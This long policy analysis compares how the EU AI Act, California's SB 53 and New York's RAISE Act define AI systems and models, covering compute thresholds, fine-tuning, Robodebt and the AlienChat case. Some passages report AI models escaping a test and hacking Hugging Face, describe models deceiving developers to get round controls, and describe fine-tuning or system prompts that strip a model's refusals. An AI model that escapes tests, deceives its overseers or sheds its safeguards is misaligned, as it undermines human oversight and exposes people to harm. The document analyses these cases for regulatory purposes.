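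*AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argues that logistic regression counts as an AI system when an organisation uses it to make decisions about people. It relies on the Commission's explanation that the excluded systems adjust themselves to compute more efficiently but stop short of "permitting adjustments of their decision making models in an intelligent way". Fitting a credit formula to past loans, however, does change how the bank decides whom to lend to.

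That reading is better because the bank is predicting who will repay, which has little to do with making an optimisation program faster, and because its method matches the Commission's description of learning from labelled data. But a bank that took the opposite view in good faith could quote the guidelines in its defence, and a regulator would have to explain why their mention of logistic regression does not apply.

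### Objections to the test, and the Commission's answer

The ICCL also finds a contradiction between the guidelines and the Act. According to Recital 12, the capacity to infer "transcends basic data processing". In the guidelines, the Commission writes that regression methods have the capacity to infer but do not transcend basic data processing. These statements conflict unless "infer" has a weaker meaning in the guidelines than in the recital. A court would probably follow the recital, because it is part of the Act and the guidelines are not binding.

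Matheson's *EU Commission publishes guidelines on definition of an AI system* concludes that it is still unclear when software crosses from basic computation into AI. The firm thinks the Commission focused on explaining each element of the definition and did not give companies the certainty they had hoped for. A company with forty old scoring tools, for example, needs to know which of them to test and document, and a case-by-case answer does not help it plan a budget.

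Unequal treatment is the more serious problem for the people affected. Under Article 86 of the Act, a person subject to a significant decision based on a high-risk AI system can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role, as Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) describes. If the regression is an AI system, an applicant refused by the second bank would have that right, but she would not have it if the first bank refused her for the same reasons.

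One reasonable defence of treating the banks differently is that some of their systems are harder to interpret. Anyone at the first bank can read the formula and say why the bank refused her, whereas hundreds of trees are difficult to interpret even for the people who trained them. Rules about documentation and human oversight are more useful when nobody can easily see the reasoning. This justifies extra duties for the boosted trees, but it is a much weaker reason to separate the hand-written points from the regression, since both are equally easy to read.

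The Commission argues that a precise test would soon be out of date. It writes that nobody should apply the definition "mechanically" and that "exhaustive lists" of what counts as an AI system are impossible, so regulators must assess each system's architecture and functions. The law firm CMS's *"AI systems" within the meaning of the AI Act* also says that a definition flexible enough to cover new technology will leave room for argument. In its announcement, *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*, the Commission undertook to update the guidelines as new cases arise.

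A list of techniques would also be easy to avoid. If the Act named boosted trees, a lender could switch to a method with similar results and a different name. The Commission says "the vast majority" of AI systems face no regulatory requirements under the Act. That is slightly overstated, because firms must support their staff's understanding of any AI system they provide or use. The definition matters most for prohibited, high-risk and certain transparency-related uses, where a wrong classification does the most harm.

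The argument for flexibility is good for techniques that do not exist yet, but it is weak for logistic regression, which is long established and will not change before the guidelines are next revised. The Commission could state plainly whether a regression trained to score people is an AI system, and the definition would remain just as adaptable.

### Robodebt: serious harm from simple arithmetic

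Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much damage software can do without any inference. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used it to find and recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures. Where officials had no fortnightly records, the scheme divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

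Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost the job, and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Their annual income was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The calculation therefore attributed A$1,000 to each fortnight in which they had earned nothing, and the government demanded repayment of benefits they had been entitled to.

When Australia's Federal Court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful claims against about 433,000 people at more than A$1.7 billion. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". By its figures, the scheme saved about A$406 million and cost about A$971 million to run and unwind.

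An identical scheme in the EU would probably fall outside Article 3(1), because people wrote the rule and the software divided, compared and subtracted, which is basic data processing. An average is also the Commission's standard example of simple prediction. A lawyer for the claimants could point out that the scheme matched tax records with welfare records, and that "matching" is on the list of logic-based operations. But a great deal of office software also matches records, and the harm came from the averaging. If the government had trained a model on past cases to estimate each person's overpayment, the system would probably have been high-risk, because Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to grant or reclaim essential benefits.

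Other laws would still apply. The Australian scheme failed because social security law required the government to establish what a person had earned in the relevant fortnights, and an average could not show that. A similar scheme in an EU country could fail under national administrative law for the same reason. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, would also apply, because it covers personal data regardless of the technique used to process it. It requires data to be accurate and restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing.

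The Court of Justice has read that restriction broadly. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, a credit agency calculated a probability and a bank made the lending decision. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* explains that the Court treated the agency's calculation as an automated decision where the bank "draws strongly on" it. A scheme like Robodebt would probably still fall under the rule if an official signed the averaged debt notices without checking them. The same reasoning could help an applicant whom the first bank refuses on hand-written points, since the GDPR does not depend on how the bank chose the points.

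These laws do not replace everything the AI Act would have added. The GDPR can require an impact assessment before risky processing begins, but it does not impose the Act's full set of duties on whoever builds the software. Claimants may also win in court only years after repaying the money.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, usually called the digital omnibus. The regulation did not change Article 3(1), so the uncertainty about logistic regression remains. Its only changes to the Act's definitions were to narrow "safety component", which matters for machines and vehicles, and to add entries for small and medium-sized companies.

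The dates changed more. High-risk duties for employment, credit scoring and the other stand-alone uses in Annex III have been postponed to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The original date was 2 August 2026, so the second and third banks have 16 more months before those duties apply to them. For high-risk AI inside regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules*. The definition itself has applied since February 2025, together with the first list of prohibited practices.

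Some amendments changed what follows from being an AI system:

- The EU prohibited AI systems for making sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also reaches general image tools that foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards. Both prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian communications regulator.
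- Firms must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Previously they had to ensure it, as far as they could.
- Providers and deployers of any AI system may, under strict conditions, process sensitive personal data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias. Before, the Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems.

The last change gives some lenders a reason to want their software to count as an AI system. If the second bank's regression is one, the bank can rely on the new permission to check whether its formula treats ethnic groups differently. The first bank's hand-written points produce the same refusals, but that bank cannot rely on the permission and would need another legal basis for the check.

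### No court ruling on the definition yet

As of early December 2026, the Court of Justice does not appear to have interpreted Article 3(1), and no regulator seems to have published a decision that depends on it. The cases that have reached the Court all come from the Sofia District Court in Bulgaria and mostly concern other parts of the Act.

*Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) concerns a dispute between a mobile phone company and a customer over automatically generated bills. The Bulgarian judge sent 17 questions to the Court of Justice, several of them about whether the customer could demand an explanation of the algorithm under Article 86. The judge did not ask whether billing software is an AI system. On the Commission's approach, a program that adds up call charges and a cancellation fee would probably not be one, and the right to an explanation under the Act would then not arise.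 In December 2025, the Court of Justice rejected a further reference from the same Bulgarian court, in a dispute between the same parties, as manifestly inadmissible. The order in *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026) cites a lack of sufficient information.

The reference that comes closest to addressing the definition is C-245/25, a dispute between two insurers that EU Law Radar listed as pending in August 2026. An expert witness had used software to prepare a report for the court. MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court* (2026) describes the software as simulating a road accident from data the expert entered. The Bulgarian judge asks whether a high-risk AI system includes a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence".

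The "or" in that question matters because, if producing an automatic result were enough, the payroll program and the hand-written scorecard would also count as AI systems, and Recital 12 would exclude little. On the Commission's reading, a simulation that only applies the physics of speed, mass and braking would probably fall outside the definition. But the Court could answer no without interpreting Article 3(1), because the relevant high-risk category covers AI that assists a judicial authority, and EU Law Radar notes that a court-appointed expert is not one.

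## Laws that regulate the trained model

Most of the EU AI Act applies only to AI systems, but the Act also imposes duties on developers of certain models, whether or not anyone has built a system around those models. California and New York have passed laws that cover only the largest models.

The main reason to regulate a model directly is that hundreds of products can use it. Suppose a developer licenses a language model to 500 firms, which turn it into CV screeners, banking assistants and homework tutors. If the model readily explains how to grow a dangerous virus, each firm can add a filter, but a regulator with power only over systems would have to deal with the same fault 500 times. Most of the firms access the model over the internet without holding its weights, and none has the training records. The developer can test the model before release and retrain it for everyone.

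A remedy aimed at a product can also leave the problem in the model. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI had trained the underlying model on personal data. The authority let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that the personal data may have stayed embedded in the model, unaffected by the disclosures.

The case for regulating the developer is weaker for open-weight models, because anyone can download and change them, and the developer cannot get the copies back.

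### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

The Act defines only one kind of AI model, the general-purpose AI model, and has no definition of AI models in general. Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different systems. The definition excludes models used for research or prototypes before release. Recital 97 explains that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system.

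A firm cannot measure "significant generality" directly, so the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from a text description.

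A developer needs roughly 10^23 operations to train a model with a billion parameters (mainly its weights) on a large amount of data. Recital 98 gives a billion parameters as a sign of generality. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one), so a model of that size would reach 10^23 after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission first suggested 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final texts by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that its examples of smaller models came from academic and non-profit research and did not represent the models the Act should cover.

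Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for regulators and give the firms that build on the model the information they need. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers that release a model's weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties, but not from the duties on copyright and training content.

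Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks that come from the most advanced capabilities. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Open-source models are not exempt from these duties. The Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A provider can argue that its model is less capable than expected for that amount of computation, but the European Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have already dealt with the risk. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

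A developer that puts its own model into its own chatbot and offers the chatbot in the EU is the provider of both the model and the system, so these duties apply even if it never sells the model separately. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

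### When a firm that changes a model becomes its provider

The European Commission treats everything the original developer does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A change by another firm can create a new model with a new provider, but the Act does not specify when. The Commission thinks the change must significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats a modification that uses more than one third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

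Consider a model with 500 billion parameters whose developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens. By the six-operations rule, the original run took:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 operations

One third of that is 10^25 operations. To exceed this threshold, another firm would have to train the model on a further 3.3 trillion tokens. If it instead fine-tuned the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, using 33 million tokens, about as much text as a few hundred books, the fine-tuning would take 10^20 operations, or one hundred-thousandth of the threshold. The firm would not meet the Commission's criterion for becoming a provider, even if the fine-tuning completely removed the model's safety training.

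The one-third figure is only an indication, so the Commission could still argue, with support from its own wording, that removing the safeguards had significantly changed the systemic risk. The firm could reply that it had relied on the published number. The Commission expressly allows for exceptional models that the 10^23 test misclassifies, but it makes no similar allowance for small modifications with large effects.

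The original developer probably remains responsible for changes below the threshold. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by saying that a developer cannot reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change a model's risks, which implies that it should foresee the effects of smaller ones. The developer's Article 55 duties also last for the model's whole life. This responsibility is workable when customers fine-tune the model through the developer's own service, because the developer can check what they are doing, but much less workable once other people have the weights on their own computers.

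The Commission chose a fraction over a fixed number because training on the same text requires more operations on a larger model. A fixed number would cover light edits to huge models and miss thorough changes to small ones. If a firm cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. In the example, a firm that did not know the original figure would need a third as much compute to become a provider as a firm that did.

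| Original run | Another firm's modification | One third of the original | Does the firm become a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 | 10^20 | 10^25 | No |
| 3 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 10^25 | Yes, with systemic-risk duties |
| 8 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^25 | Yes, with systemic-risk duties |
| 9 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | No |

The original developer of the model that started at 9 × 10^24 operations stayed below the systemic-risk threshold. The modified version is above it, at 1.1 × 10^25 operations in total, but the firm that modified it did too little further training to become a provider. On a literal reading, nobody has Article 55 duties for the modified version unless the Commission intervenes.

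A firm that becomes a provider by modifying a model usually has to document only the modification and the data it used. If the original model had systemic risk, the firm must also notify the Commission and meet the Article 55 duties. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

### Why lawmakers count operations

Compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number, which the European Commission considers fairly easy for developers to estimate. Developers also know this number early because they have to reserve computers before training starts, whereas testing has to wait until the model exists. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations, which can happen before training begins.

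The Commission concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It describes nine models that are not general-purpose, yet six of them pass the 10^23 test. For example, a model trained to transcribe speech using 10^24 operations passes because it produces text, but it can only transcribe. The Commission chose these cases to explain the exceptions, so they don't show how often the test is wrong. They do show that a firm cannot determine whether its model is general-purpose by calculating compute alone.

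Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, can produce the opposite mistake. Under the guidelines, the developer counts the operations it used to generate private training data, but not those that trained the larger model. Suppose the larger model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, generating its answers took 5 × 10^23, and training the smaller model on them took 10^24. The smaller model's total is 1.5 × 10^24, about a seventh of the systemic-risk threshold, regardless of how much of the larger model's ability it has acquired.

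The more basic objection is that compute measures how much training a model received, not what it learned. Training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons can take as many operations as training it to comply. Compute is still a reasonable way to choose which new models need close testing, because a very large training run usually produces a capable model and the Commission can correct the classification of models wrongly included or left out. It is a poor way to judge modifications, because the most worrying ones may change which requests a model refuses without changing its abilities.

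### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. The act (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025) defines an "artificial intelligence model" as "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. This is almost exactly the OECD's definition of an AI system, so taken alone, it would classify an entire CV screener as a model.

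The narrower definitions that follow prevent most of the confusion. A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which is ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The model in the earlier example, trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, is therefore subject to the EU's heaviest duties for models but to none under SB 53.

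A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has started to. It must publish a short report on each new frontier model it releases, covering, for example, intended uses and restrictions, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally. A company whose largest model was trained with 9 × 10^25 operations has none of these duties, even if it has $50 billion in revenue.

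Later training counts toward the total. If a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on the main run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the developer is covered. Coverage is less clear if a second firm does the reinforcement learning. The result seems to be a frontier model, because the California Legislature adds the original run to the modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". But a firm is a frontier developer only if it "has used, or intends to use" enough compute itself, and the second firm used only 3 × 10^25. The more natural reading is that neither firm is covered. In the EU, the second firm would be a provider because it used more than a third of the original compute.

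SB 53 also covers only a narrow set of harms. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. Most incidents that developers must report involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has come about. Developers must also report when a model deceives them to get around controls, even if no one is injured, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

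A break-in to another company's computers might therefore go unreported if it injured nobody and did modest damage. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after its models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it asked California in August 2026 to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

The European Commission can designate a smaller model as dangerous, but California cannot. Instead, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether the Legislature should update the definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. These criteria favour keeping a compute threshold, because capability tests are a poor way to tell before training whether the law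 will apply.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a substantial amendment in March 2026. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The amendment to the RAISE Act brought New York's law close to California's. The original Senate bill required a frontier model to have taken both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute to train, but it also included models made by distillation. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, a distilled model counted if the distillation cost more than $5 million, and the Act applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on training frontier models. The amendment replaced the spending test for large developers with one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's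 *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's definitions almost word for word, including the rule on later fine-tuning, but has no distillation clause. A company that spends $6 million distilling a frontier model into a cheaper one may therefore have no duties for the cheaper model, which the original bill would have counted as a frontier model.

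| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model covered | General-purpose, normally above 10^23; systemic risk presumed above 10^25 | Foundation model above 10^26 | Foundation model above 10^26 |
| Developer covered | Any provider that puts the model on the EU market | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
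| Developer's own fine-tuning | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning by another firm | Can make that firm a provider above one third of the original compute | No separate rule | No separate rule |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | Depends on the serious-incident rules | 15 days | 72 hours |

New York also exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state. Large developers must file a statement about their ownership and contacts with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the office will charge them for its running costs. The New York State Senate set penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, but the penalty clause mentions only large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also publish and report, with no stated fine if they don't.

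### Federal attempts to override the state laws

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so overriding these laws would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

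In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would suspend some state laws for three years. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and it would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group objected that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

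Under that phrase, which state laws survive would depend on the boundary of a model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would be obvious targets. A state law about using software to refuse someone a loan would have a good chance of surviving, because it regulates a decision rather than the development of a model. The line could still cause disputes, particularly because California and New York both define a model as a kind of system.

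A Senate draft in September went further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that it would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Neither draft appears to have become law by early December 2026. In November, the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) still treated SB 53 as a law that California was putting into effect.

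### Harms that a model law can miss

Small and narrow models can do serious harm without coming near these thresholds. A bank might wrongly refuse thousands of loans because of a boosted-tree model trained in minutes on an ordinary computer. The EU's rules on high-risk systems cover that case, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no equivalent rules, so an applicant would depend on other state or federal laws.

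A specialised model can also cause the kind of catastrophe that SB 53 is meant to prevent. A model trained only on biological sequences might become good at designing dangerous viruses, but it would probably not be a foundation model, because its training data and outputs are too narrow. It would also fail the European Commission's usual test if it could not generate language, images or video. The California Legislature acknowledged part of this problem when it wrote in its findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

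Other harms come from what a firm builds around a model. In China, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a companion app, of producing obscene material. Sun and colleagues report that the court blamed them rather than the developer of the underlying model, because components of the app had led the model to produce the material. A law that imposed duties only on the model's developer would not have covered the app's developers.

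Without using any more training compute, a firm can rewrite the system prompt, remove a filter, give the model access to a payment service or let it work on a problem for ten hours instead of ten seconds. Each change could make the product more dangerous. SB 53 also excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. That is fair to the model's developer, but SB 53 places no duty on whoever supplied the other software.

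Later owners can also divide a large change between them. Suppose one firm adds 9 × 10^24 operations of training to the model originally trained with 3 × 10^25, then passes it to a second firm, which adds the same amount. Together they have added 1.8 × 10^25 operations, which exceeds the EU's one-third threshold, but neither firm has crossed it alone. If the original developer published the weights, it may not know about either firm.

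## Which components belong to the model and which to the system

None of these laws lists the parts of a model. Recital 97 of the EU AI Act places the user interface outside the model, but it does not mention system prompts, filters or other components. Whether these count as part of the model can determine which duties a firm has. For example, a recruitment company that alters a general-purpose model enough may become a model provider. If it alters only the software around the model, its duties depend mainly on what the finished system is for.

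### A test for trained parameters

Sun and colleagues propose a practical test based on one of the several senses of "model" in the OECD's 2024 memorandum. In that sense, a model is a core component of a system, with parameters that change while the developer builds it and usually stay fixed afterwards. Under the test, something belongs to the model if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters. Sun and colleagues also include the architecture, because the parameters cannot produce an output without it.

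They therefore define a model as "trained parameters and their architecture". A system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes inputs from an environment and returns outputs to it, and the configuration that connects these with any other components. The table applies the test to a job-application screener that uses a language model.

| Part | Example in the screener | Component of the system? | Trained parameters? | Where it belongs |
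|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers inside the language model | Yes | Yes | Model |
| Prompt | One applicant's CV and the request to assess it | No, it is data passing through | No | Neither |
| Activations | Intermediate numbers the model computes while it processes the CV | No, they do not persist | No | Neither |
| System prompt | The standing instruction to assess only the listed requirements | Yes, if the vendor stores it with the product | No | System |
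| Retrieval database | The employer's past job descriptions | Yes, if the vendor builds it in | No | System |
| Temperature | How much chance affects the choice of each word | It is a setting | No | System |
| Rule-based filter | A list of banned words | Yes | No | System |
| Trained filter | A small model that flags insulting summaries | Yes | Yes | System, probably as a second model |
| Fine-tuning adapter | Extra weights trained on recruitment files | Yes | Yes | Model |

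To save computing power, a developer can freeze a model's original weights and train a small add-on, called an adapter, that adjusts their effect. The vendor may store the adapter in a separate file, but it does not work alone. Sun and colleagues count trained parts as one model when they work together to produce a single result and cannot do so separately. By this rule, an adapter and the weights it adjusts are one model. So is a "mixture of experts", in which each input passes through only a few of many sub-networks.

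Sun and colleagues also apply the test to data. They assign training data to the model, because it shaped the weights, and they treat data that the software looks up during use as part of the system. Suppose an applicant asks a vendor to erase her old CV. If the CV is in the retrieval database, the vendor can delete the file. If the developer trained the model on the CV, deleting the file doesn't change the weights, and the vendor may have no way to change them.

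### Filters and bundles

Trained filters are the hardest entry in the table to classify. In their own table, Sun and colleagues count filters as part of a model "in some cases", but they later describe output filters as system components. By their rule about single results, a filter that checks finished summaries for insults is better regarded as a second model inside the same system, because it can do its job without the language model. However, if a vendor replaces a list of 500 banned words with a small trained filter, the product then gains a model even though the filter does the same job. A law that required tests of "every model" would cover the new filter but not the list, even if the list made more mistakes.

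Sun and colleagues are also inconsistent about system prompts. They accept that a stored system prompt can be a component of the system, but their tables treat it as an input. This doesn't affect the model's boundary, because a system prompt contains no trained parameters. It makes more sense for a duty to document the system to cover the stored prompt, since their definition of a system includes configuration.

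Companies make it harder to separate the model from the system by selling a model, its filters and its system prompt as one product. Their names for the documents describing these products have also changed. OpenAI published a "model card", a document on a model's abilities and risks, for GPT-3, but has used "system card" since GPT-4. Anthropic made the same switch with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind called its document for Gemini 3 Pro a model card even though it covers safety filters in the product.

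Sun and colleagues argue that a firm selling a model bundled with other components is still the provider of a model, because the packaging does not change the model itself. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, developers should also use filters and restricted access to reduce a model's risks. A developer can therefore meet a duty about its model partly through system components.

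A test result for the whole product applies only while its components stay together. Suppose a model without its filter gives harmful answers to 40 of 100 dangerous requests, and the filter blocks 38 of those answers. The developer can truthfully report two harmful answers for the product, but a firm that downloads only the weights gets a model that gives all 40. The developer therefore needs to state in the test report whether the filter was on. Sun and colleagues support a proposal that would help by having each provider state in its documentation exactly where it considers its model to end.

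The test is narrower than the laws that might use it. Sun and colleagues wrote it for neural networks, so it doesn't cover a bank's hand-written scorecard, which has no trained parameters. For other kinds of AI, they define a model more broadly as the reasoning or knowledge core of a system. That definition could include the scorecard, but it is much harder to apply to individual components.

### How much has the model changed?

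An adapter belongs to the model, but that does not settle whether adding a new one creates a new model. Some researchers would decide this by comparing the model's behaviour before and after the change. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two ways to measure the difference directly.

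Their preferred method compares capability profiles. An evaluator estimates how difficult a task the model can handle in each of four broad areas, one of which is quantitative and logical reasoning. The evaluator then adds up the differences between the original and the altered model:

distance = |change in area 1| + |change in area 2| + |change in area 3| + |change in area 4|

Suppose one firm raises a model's reasoning score from 4 to 4.6, and a second firm raises it from 4.6 to 5.2. If the threshold were a change of 1 and regulators compared each version only with the one before it, neither firm would cross it, because each raised the score by only 0.6. The two changes add up to 1.2, so comparing the final version with the original could reveal a large modification that several owners had divided between them, as long as their changes didn't cancel each other out.

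The other method compares answers to individual questions. Two models can have the same overall score but succeed and fail on different questions, so Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

agreement = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than between two unrelated models with the same accuracy. Suppose the original and the altered model each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly and choose the same option 70 per cent of the time. They would agree by chance on about 65 per cent of questions, which is the sum of 0.8 × 0.8 for both being right and 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓ for both making the same mistake. The result is (0.70 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or roughly 0.14. The modification has greatly changed which questions the model gets right, although its accuracy is the same.

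Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles because the second method depends heavily on the choice of questions, and a general-purpose model has too many uses to test them all. But capability profiles could miss the same case as the Commission's compute guideline. If a firm fine-tunes a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, the model's capabilities may not change, and the distance between its profiles before and after could be close to zero. The researchers acknowledge that a model's tendencies can change while its capabilities do not. They suggest adding tendencies to the profile but leave the details to future work.

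They also leave the threshold to policymakers. In the worked example in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026), fine-tuning reduced the rate at which a model recommended urgent care from 29.0 to 10.8 per cent. Intervening on one of the model's internal layers brought the rate back up to 22.6 per cent, which is good evidence that much of the fault lay in the model and not in a filter or prompt. But the EU's definition of a substantial modification contains no numerical threshold, so even a precise measurement does not establish whether the system needs a new assessment.

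### Looking for new risks

*The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2025) proposes judging a modification by its consequences as well as its size. A firm would become the provider of a modified model if its modification passed the one-third compute threshold, or if a structured check found that the change created a major risk. The check, called "consequence scanning", borrows from the methods engineers use to work out how a product might fail.

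Hacker and Holweg worry about a gap in the Act. Suppose a firm fine-tunes a powerful model on hate speech and releases it as a chatbot. The original developer may know nothing about it, and a chatbot is not normally a high-risk system. If the firm has also stayed below the compute threshold, nobody may have a duty to assess the new danger. Under their test, the firm would become a provider because of what it trained the model to do.

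Under the same test, adding a retrieval database or system prompt does not usually make a firm a model provider. A firm that connects a model to its ordinary archive would not become one, but a firm that connects it to the files of a nuclear oversight agency might. Hacker and Holweg also discuss a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated manual and endangers a factory worker. They would leave this case to liability law and any rules on high-risk systems, because the fault is in the choice of documents. Testing the model against the outdated manual would not reveal the error.

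These approaches can give different answers about the same change.

| Change by a second firm | Sun and colleagues: is it a change to the model? | Pacchiardi and colleagues: would capability profiles detect it? | Hacker and Holweg: does the firm become a model provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief fine-tuning that removes refusals | Yes | Perhaps not | Yes, if the check finds a major risk |
| A system prompt that calls for hate speech | No | They do not count prompts as model changes | Possibly |
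| Retrieval from an ordinary company archive | No | They do not count added documents as model changes | Normally no |

In the second row, Hacker and Holweg would treat a firm as the provider of a modified model although the model itself is unchanged. They have identified a real risk, but a model provider's duties don't suit such a firm. A firm that has written only a system prompt has no training data to summarise and may know little about how the developer built the model. It would be better to give the firm a duty as the provider of a dangerous system. Sun and colleagues make a similar general recommendation that legislators explicitly widen a law, rather than redefine a technical term, when the term is too narrow for the law's purpose.

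The Act already has such a route for high-risk uses: a firm that repurposes an ordinary AI system for a high-risk use becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Hacker and Holweg think this happens as soon as a personnel department uses ChatGPT to initially screen a few candidates, even if staff check the results by hand. Schnurr is less certain about a similar case. Neither reading covers the hate-speech chatbot, which would need a new rule.

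### AlienChat: convictions for what the app's developers added

The case against the developers of AlienChat, a Chinese companion app that ran on another company's language model, shows how much can depend on a system prompt. According to the Yangtse Evening Post's *国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案二审宣判* (2026), the trial court found that the developers had written and revised system prompts to overcome the model's restrictions, which let the app keep producing obscene text. They also promoted popular characters and rewarded the users who created them. The app had about 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of them paying, and took in more than 3.6 million yuan in membership fees.

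The police experts randomly sampled 150 paying users and classed 3,618 of their 12,495 chats (29 per cent) as obscene. These chats involved 141 of the users. In September 2025, the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai convicted two developers of producing obscene material for profit and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months.

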